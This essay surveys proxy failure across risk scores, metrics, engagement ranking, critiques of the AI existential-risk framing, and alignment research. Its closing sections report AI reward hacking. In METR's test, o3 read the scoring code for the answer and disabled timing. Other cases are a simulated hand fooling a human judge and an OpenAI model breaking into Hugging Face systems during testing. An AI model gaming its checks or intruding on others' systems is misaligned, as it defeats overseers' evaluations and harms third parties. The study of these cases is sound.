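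On these figures, a model trained on arrests for violent crime would probably underestimate the risk from Black offenders relative to White ones. For drug and traffic offences, where police choose where to look, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence of the opposite bias. So arrest is a poor proxy, but the direction of the error depends on the offence and the place. Jacobs and Wallach write that COMPAS, by relying on arrests, "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". That claim is too simple for violent crime, although it would also be racist for police to neglect Black victims.

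Developers often respond to a weak model by giving it more information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that this can backfire when the label is bad. In an invented example, police make an arrest for one in two offences in district A and one in four in district B. Two people, one from each district, have two past arrests each, so the best guess is that the first committed four offences and the second eight. If the average is four in both districts and people tend to move halfway back towards it, the first person can be expected to commit four more offences and the second six. That gives two expected arrests for the first person and one and a half for the second. A model that knows the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a court that reads this as a forecast of crime will wrongly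 conclude that the first person is likely to commit more offences. A model that doesn't know the district will make a smaller error by rating them equally.

In general, let Y be the target, Y′ the label, X the information a model already has and Z a new piece of information. If, among people with the same X, Z rises with Y′ but falls with Y, or the reverse, then a model without Z predicts Y at least as well as a model with it. This version of the theorem assumes the prediction is linear in Z. If the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to X and Z, more information doesn't hurt.

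Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from one large US county. They had to simulate true offending because it can't be observed, and whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on what they assumed about crime there. Their second test, which is stronger, used a synthetic copy of the hospital data from the cost study. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients with high needs at every programme size tested, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that has to use cost as its label could therefore reduce the harm by giving the model fewer inputs.

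### What happens when people rely on a metric

Arrests would be a poor proxy for crime even if nobody tried to influence the numbers. Thomas and Uminsky are more concerned with what happens once an organisation relies on a metric. They argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, that people will game metrics, that metrics overemphasise the short term, and that companies gather many online metrics in highly addictive environments.

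Their best example of gaming comes from English hospitals in the 2000s, which had targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been seen within that time. Software can be just as easy to fool. At least 22 American states used essay-grading programs that rewarded long sentences and sophisticated vocabulary, and computer-generated gibberish full of such words scored well.

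Wells Fargo illustrates the short-term problem. The bank wanted lasting relationships with customers and measured them by how many products each customer bought. Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts, which did not build the relationships the bank wanted.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that clicks and viewing time are a poor guide to what people would choose in a healthier setting, because companies design sites like YouTube to hold people's attention. They dispute Google's 2012 claim that people who watch more YouTube are probably happier with what they find. They borrow an analogy from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, of a school cafeteria that serves a child another plate of junk food as soon as the last one is empty. They also cite a study of about 11,000 shopping websites that found manipulative design on 11.1% of them, which is weak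 evidence that video feeds are addictive.

Thomas and Uminsky propose keeping metrics but using several at once, because it is harder to game them all. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They also want organisations to combine numbers with people's own accounts of their experience, and to involve those most affected from the start of a metric's design. They advise against combining several metrics into a single score. That is good advice for a manager, but it is harder to follow in machine learning, because standard training minimises a single quantity.

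Thomas and Uminsky also draw on alignment research, citing reward hacking, with the example of a Go-playing program that learned to pass forever, and quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Thomas and Uminsky note that this reduces performance somewhat and requires a safe set of actions to choose from. Reward hacking usually refers to what an algorithm does by itself, but people did the gaming in the hospital and bank examples, and Thomas and Uminsky say they are interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour.

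### Engagement as a proxy for what people value

Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users want the posts this ranking selects. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

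Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The tweets it selected were also angrier, by 0.47, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people said they wanted in general, but a bad one for political content.

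Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too, at least for anyone who hopes social media will expose people to opposing views. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, and a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided the problem.

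The Twitter study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political polarisation. Milli and colleagues also mention later research on YouTube, which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links. That finding weakens one of Thomas and Uminsky's main examples, the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an AI safety research group, funded the Twitter study, so safety researchers also fund work on this standard concern of AI ethics.

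### The case for refusing some predictions

Wang and colleagues challenge an assumption behind efforts to improve labels and metrics, that an organisation should be making the prediction at all. They focus on what they call predictive optimisation, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the result. They searched 387 news reports, papers and other sources, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with especially serious consequences. Their project page lists what each one predicts.

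| System | Target | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, e.g. graduating within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
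| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | An assessment that someone is at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Entry to a care programme |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or policy lapse | Whether to insure, and at what price |

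Wang and colleagues argue that seven flaws recur in systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. One is that the label a system predicts can differ from the outcome decision-makers care about. Another is that a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. A third is that the training data may not match the people a system judges. For example, one pre-trial tool learned from 1.5 million cases across the United States, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in those cases, so courts there detain too many people.

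They also think that people's futures are hard to predict. Even in medicine, performance can fall well short of what a developer claims. The software company Epic advertised a sepsis predictor with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but independent researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who gets the disease above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

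The remaining flaws concern fairness, appeals and gaming. Adjusting an algorithm can't remove the social inequalities behind different outcomes. A proper appeals process needs staff and explanations, which reduces the savings developers promise. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly flagged about 30,000 parents for welfare fraud, and many had no way to correct the data behind the accusation. The risk of gaming was one reason for rejecting a proposal to give donor kidneys to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have done well under it, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after themselves.

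Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for every flaw in every system. For some systems the evidence is thin, and for Velogica all of it is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute mostly to company secrecy and a lack of research. They picked the eight systems for their importance and took the flaws from past controversies. Their survey is good evidence that the flaws are common, but it doesn't measure how much harm each flaw does or whether human decision-makers would do better.

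They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, whereas until now critics have had to show that it is. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer first, and say that those without satisfactory answers "should not be permitted to move forward". They have little objection to some predictions, such as a travel agency guessing who wants a holiday, but they ask for stronger justification when a decision has severe consequences, when the government makes it, or when people can't go elsewhere. Their alternatives include simpler models, fixed eligibility rules, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

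The cost algorithm (Optum ImpactPro) is one of the eight systems Wang and colleagues discuss. It is also the best evidence against their claim that redesign can't easily fix these flaws, because changing the label removed most of the racial gap in the company's own test. They could reply that this is not a complete fix, since a better label still doesn't identify who would benefit most from the programme and patients still need a way to appeal.

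### Measuring generative AI

Chatbots and other generative systems raise the same measurement problems, because their developers want qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can observe directly. As a shortcut, developers often have a language model grade another model's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, but if a judge consistently scores long answers too highly, averaging keeps that bias and makes the wrong result look more certain.

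Rebecca Johnson's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, is about measuring the values a model expresses. Johnson found that LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". By Jacobs and Wallach's standard, a test that used only one of those wordings would be unreliable.

Johnson's alternative, the World Values Benchmark, asks a model questions from a large international survey, each in several wordings. It averages the results, corrects for the model's preference for particular answer words, and compares the spread of answers with the spread in each country. On a question about having gay neighbours, the answers of the model Johnson tested were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. The models are too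 old for the results to show much about current ones, but the method would work on current models too.

A single score from a single prompt can't establish what a model values, and a developer who trains a model to raise that score may change little except its answer to that prompt. The wording results support these claims, but not Johnson's broader conclusion that benchmarks help to create what they appear to measure.

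## Why many of these scholars reject the existential-risk framing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (letter reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

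*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, was among the research the institute cited. The paper criticises the rush to build ever larger language models, but its reasons differ from the institute's and include energy use, prejudice in the training text, and readers' habit of assuming that fluent prose reflects understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in 2020 in a dispute over the paper and says the company forced her out.

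The four authors answered on March 31 with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

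Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems for tracing and watermarking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters alone. But they objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around these proposals, which they thought turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products put out.

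The two texts agree more on policy than their tone suggests. The institute had also asked for auditing, new regulators and liability when AI causes harm, and had raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. But it said little about people whom existing systems had already hurt, and it justified its proposals mainly by what future systems might do.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute had proposed a rule based on a construct, power, without explaining how to measure it. Fairness scholars make the same complaint about risk scores.

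Two months later, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories ran the companies that the four authors wanted to hold responsible.

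### Blame

The first argument against the framing is that talk of powerful digital minds hides the people and companies behind a system. If a model "goes rogue", the model appears to be the culprit. The four authors wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with those who build the artefacts. In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient, and builders need permits in the first place.

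Eastmoney's *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), a reprint of an interview Gebru gave to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, applies this to a case from the same season. During testing, an OpenAI model had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and much of the coverage described the AI as having escaped. In Gebru's account, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to exploit security holes and tested it without isolating the test environment from the internet, and the model did what they had trained it to do. She thinks the incident reveals a lack of basic security practice, and that calling it an escape spares the company embarrassment. She worries about companies making the same excuse when a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, by blaming the chatbot.

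Gebru also thinks this language causes harm directly, because people who believe a system is nearly all-knowing will use it where they shouldn't. Her interviewer raised an American press story about a military AI system that had wrongly reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board when an officer discovered that an AI had written the report and that it was false. Gebru blamed both the companies that push error-prone products into such uses and the people who act on unverified output.

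She seems right about who should answer for these failures. But the case for existential risk is compatible with holding the company responsible, and a court can hold a firm liable for damage its software does, however the software came to do it. Holding someone responsible also doesn't explain what went wrong. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, though its designer was one of the most respected in the United States. Engineers had to work out how wind moves a flexible deck before they could be confident about the next long bridge.

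As Gebru says, proper isolation would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but an agent whose job is to work on the internet can't be isolated. It matters a great deal whether such an agent would attack a stranger's system to finish a task, and finding out who set up the test won't tell us that.

Gebru remarked that if an error like the one involving the merchant ship started a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger. So she accepts that AI could contribute to an enormous disaster if people trust an unreliable machine, but she rejects the scenario in which a highly capable machine causes one by pursuing its own goals. The example also shows that a system can be dangerous without understanding anything, in her sense of the word.

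Gebru's claim that the language of rogue models protects companies is plausible, but how much it protects them remains an open question. She supports the claim with examples of coverage she finds misleading, and these don't show whether readers blame the company less.

### Distraction

A second argument is that attention, money and political effort are limited, so if a large share goes to extinction risk, less is left for people whom AI is harming now. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

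Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, a messaging service, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, makes a stronger version of this argument. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten the existence of some people, such as low-wage workers, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier threats didn't matter.

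Gebru describes a similar exchange with Elon Musk in 2015 in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. His answer is at least relevant under the usual definition of an existential risk, but Gebru objects to using that definition to decide what matters most.

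Whittaker's argument is partly moral, and no survey could refute it. But extinction would also kill the people she is worried about, so concern about it isn't only concern for the privileged. Her argument works best against someone who would postpone helping those already suffering until the larger danger has passed. Few people say outright that they would do this, but people may still do it through what they fund and talk about.

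#### Evidence about public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present effects on society, such as bias, and others about its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about different risks.

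The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. If the argument were right about individuals, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants overall were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Emma Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

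In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats these experimental results as a refutation of the distraction claim. He notes that Hoes called the existential narrative "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so it is hard to suspect her of wanting to vindicate it. That is a fair point about bias, but the experiments don't test the whole claim. They measured what people said shortly after reading headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect.

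More importantly, a person can worry about both biased hiring software and human extinction, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislators have limited staff. Someone can remain fully concerned about wrongful arrests and still spend the year drafting a bill on superintelligence. Whittaker and Mitchell are mostly worried about institutions, and the experiments did not study how institutions divide their resources.

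Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They report that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. If they are right, extinction talk is unlikely to have drawn public attention away from other issues, and people who fear extinction might even be more persuasive if they talked about jobs.

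#### Evidence about policy and money

The warnings have reached governments. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind existential-risk claims, notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This influence has not displaced other concerns, since the EU's AI Act, which the code supports, also sets rules for AI in hiring, lending and policing.

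The American rules on clinical algorithms are a useful test of whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms, because they address the kind of proxy harm that fairness scholars documented. The health department published its ban on discriminatory patient care tools a year after the extinction statement, so the warnings didn't stop it. When the department retreated in 2026, it cited constitutional doubts and compliance costs, neither of which concerns extinction. But the final rule dropping the model cards came out in October 2026, during a loud public argument about whether AI would kill everyone. More people might have objected in a quieter month, but the timing alone can't establish that.

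Attention to one kind of risk sometimes seems to help the other. In November 2023, on the day Britain opened an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave a speech in London about present harms. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a pensioner to lose a health plan because of a faulty algorithm. At the same time, the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, including work on behalf of workers and marginalised groups. The foundations might have given that money anyway, or given more if the summit had been about discrimination. Still, the case shows that a high-profile event about extreme risks can leave room for work on present harms.

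The evidence is thinner for news coverage. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, set off the debate of autumn 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Ball is dismayed by how little journalists questioned these claims. Gebru lists subjects she thinks the story crowded out, including data centres' use of water, the theft of writers' and artists' work, and chatbots that are addictive to children. But a long run of extinction headlines doesn't by itself show that these subjects got less coverage than they would have otherwise.

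The claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms seems wrong, at least over the short periods the experiments covered. The claim about institutions has been neither proved nor refuted, and it may be true of particular newsrooms, funders or committees even if it isn't true in general.

### Ideology and interest

The third argument concerns where extinction warnings come from and whom they benefit. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the part about ideology in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to transforming or surpassing human beings through technology. The rationalist community is devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism tries to do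 the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the people, possibly trillions, who might live in the far future.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym was practical, because people like Nick Bostrom have ties to so many of these movements that listing every connection for each person became unmanageable. Gebru says she was mainly interested in eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. She and Torres trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to that tradition, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and led the British Eugenics Society. They argue that old ideas about superior and inferior minds survive in the AGI movement, and that its followers use the language of safety and benefiting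 humanity to escape accountability.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on who influenced Bostrom. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined job by checking whether it does that job safely, but nobody can specify what a complete safety test for AGI would cover, because AGI has no defined job. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks.

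The history doesn't show whether the risk is real. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet researchers who audit algorithms for racial bias still use their methods. Whether those methods work doesn't depend on what Pearson and Fisher believed. Likewise, whether a capable system would pursue a faulty objective to disastrous lengths depends on how such systems behave. Some people who have come to fear this, such as Hinton and Bengio, made their careers in academic machine learning and not in any of the seven movements. Members of the movements also disagree about whether to build AI as soon as possible or stop it.

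An idea's origin matters when people ask others to take it on trust. Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best, and quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Building a language model doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity. Gebru notes that Hinton once wrongly predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. She says she gives no credence to claims by people from the AI companies unless they publish their data and code for others to check. This is a good rule for claims about unreleased models, but a weaker reply to arguments that anyone can examine, such as the argument from faulty proxies.

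#### Whom the warnings serve

Gebru sees self-interest in the warnings about existential risk. She told Duran that they carry a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if others do. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, meaning that the industry controls the authorities that should restrain it. Her main example is a set of voluntary safety standards that President Trump and several technology executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, after weeks of warnings from the companies. In the Eastmoney interview, she calls the ceremony a performance.

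Critics suspected the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) motives as early as 2023. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, so he had a personal reason to welcome a pause that would hold OpenAI back. Mitchell thought the letter promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI".

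Gebru's account has some merit. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it as powerful, which may appeal to investors and generals. If the danger is that the wrong people will build it first, the obvious remedy is to help the right people do so. The September agreement also fits her account well, since it left the companies to police themselves.

Still, the explanation is too flexible to predict much, because it fits whether or not the companies list. Gebru told Duran that the companies were stepping up their warnings ahead of stock market listings, and also that they were using the warnings as an excuse not to list.

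The warnings also predate the products. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Coxon's accusation was not good publicity for Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Gebru observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they were founded to protect humanity from AI, and she compares the belief within these companies to a secular religion. If she is right, many people at these companies are sincere, which fits the charge of ideology better than the charge of cynical marketing. Both charges could be true, since people often believe what suits them.

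Goudarzi asked why people who fear extinction keep building AI. It's a fair question, and a poor answer would count heavily against them. But they could still be right about the danger, just as a smoker can be right that smoking kills.

The argument about ideology and interest is most useful for understanding priorities. Gebru points out that Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also belongs to the circle of effective altruists who, she says, fund METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies. Shared backers are a good reason to want a second evaluation from people with other funders, even though they don't prove the first is wrong. Gebru suggests experienced security specialists. She makes a similar point about the demand to slow down, arguing that it is based on the assumption that AI can only develop towards giant models in giant data centres, so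 that the only choice is how fast. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks, which people who had spent years preparing for superintelligence might never think to ask for.

### Who denies the risk and who ranks it low

These scholars differ a good deal about the risk itself, and some think it is not real. Gebru now says so directly. She told The Paper that the world's media are giving a platform to people who warn of an existential risk that doesn't exist, and that these people's scenarios only make sense if the laws of physics don't apply. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue something similar in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies. They see enthusiasts and doomsayers as promoting two versions of the same hype, since both believe that an all-powerful machine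 is coming, and they recommend ridicule as one response.

Other scholars don't rule out existential risk from AI but give it lower priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, argues that more urgent risks should come first, because AI is already causing concentrated harm and will worsen inequality and give unscrupulous governments and companies more power. It adds that these problems can be reduced now, without a scientific breakthrough. The essay also asks why anyone would trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do "the hard work of addressing those that are already with us". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) ranks the risks similarly. It accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that other harms are more pressing while research money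 is short.

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who audits AI systems, belongs closer to this group. In 2023 she attended a closed meeting on AI in the US Senate with Musk and other technology leaders. Afterwards she wrote an essay for *The Atlantic*, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, which is mainly about priorities. Raji is also known for a separate objection, that many deployed systems don't work.

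A third set of critics objects to the framing but not to the concern. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the view of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that "superintelligence" and AGI get too much attention when highly capable models already need governing, and that the prevailing stories about AI do not settle who is responsible. In Undark, a law professor who specialises in AI describes many signatories of the extinction statement as respected colleagues and believes most of them are genuinely afraid, but worries that a public fixation on extinction could benefit the industry whatever the signatories intended.

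Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter are Oxford professors who have written extensively on discrimination by algorithms. In *AI's existential crisis* (October 2026), they argue that the public funds and fuels AI, and that people should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of the existential risks of their own technology. That demand is reasonable whether or not the warnings are true.

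These divisions don't separate scholars who have documented proxy failures from those who haven't. Obermeyer's hospital study takes no position on extinction. Narayanan, who helped write *Against Predictive Optimization*, the survey of eight flawed prediction systems, ranks extinction low but doesn't rule it out. Raji, Bender and Hanna were co-authors of a 2021 paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which argues that popular tests of general ability lack construct validity because no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. The three studied the same faulty proxy but differ in how firmly they reject the risk. These scholars' published research is less combative than their interviews and essays, and few papers in either field attack the other side.

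What could change these scholars' minds depends on their reasons. Someone who ranks extinction low because it seems remote should rank it higher if capable systems start to behave dangerously in ways their developers can't correct. Those who object to the framing could accept the same evidence and still want to talk about the companies. Gebru would first want to see the data and the code, and the companies have not published most of either.

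## How alignment researchers explain proxy failure

Alignment researchers start from the same gap between proxy and target as fairness scholars, but they focus mostly on systems that choose actions. The hospital algorithm only predicted a number, whereas a system that chooses actions can also find ways to raise its own score that may have little to do with what its designers wanted.

### Accidents and wrong objectives

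*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave this research much of its vocabulary. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective (the score that training pushes a system to raise), are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building a machine learning system.

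"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. Sometimes the objective is wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase (a side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Sometimes the objective is right but it is impractical to check it often, for instance by asking people about every object the robot throws away. In other cases the objective is right but the robot still learns badly, for example by experimenting with a wet mop on an electrical socket.

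Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The hospital algorithm, whose cost predictions were accurate, fits this description well. But Amodei and colleagues treat fairness as a separate subject and don't discuss it, though they support work on it.

They list six sources of reward hacking.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
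|---|---|---|
| Partly observed goals | The system sees only part of what matters | The robot closes its eyes and sees no mess |
| Complicated systems | More code means more bugs to exploit | A player can run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario |
| Abstract rewards | A learned measure of success gives high marks to odd cases | Altered inputs fool a neural network |
| Goodhart's law | A correlation breaks under strong optimisation | A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain |
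| Feedback loops | The score feeds on itself | Popular ads appear in larger type and become more popular |
| Embedding in the environment | The score sits somewhere the system can reach | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts points |

Feedback loops can be harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to small incentives in training. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a scoring model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher marks to answers with mischievous creatures in them, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models.

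Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought encouraged imprecise speculation. They wrote that developers of simple systems could often correct reward hacking without much harm. An ad system with a broken feedback loop, for instance, would cost a company some revenue until someone replaced it. They expected more trouble from systems with complicated rewards, long time horizons and direct control over the world. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people had relatively limited potential to cause harm. The hospital study, published three years later, counts against that last point, since doctors reviewed the scores and corrected little or none of the bias.

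### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while defeating its purpose. It is called reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal, as in reinforcement learning. There, a system tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report having collected about 60 examples of specification gaming.

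The classic example of proxy failure comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a course quickly, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

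One remedy is to have people judge the behaviour instead of writing a formula for it, but human approval is also a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judge as if it had succeeded. They also note that developers often want systems to find unexpected solutions, such as the move that surprised Go experts in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to distinguish that kind of ingenuity from cheating.

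Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, language models can recognize what their users want, but some still cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote a program that searched the running scoring code for that answer, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the program properly, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

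How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On one of these tasks, METR tried adding instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each version. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

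METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in this way. The comparison makes the humans look slightly better than it should, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

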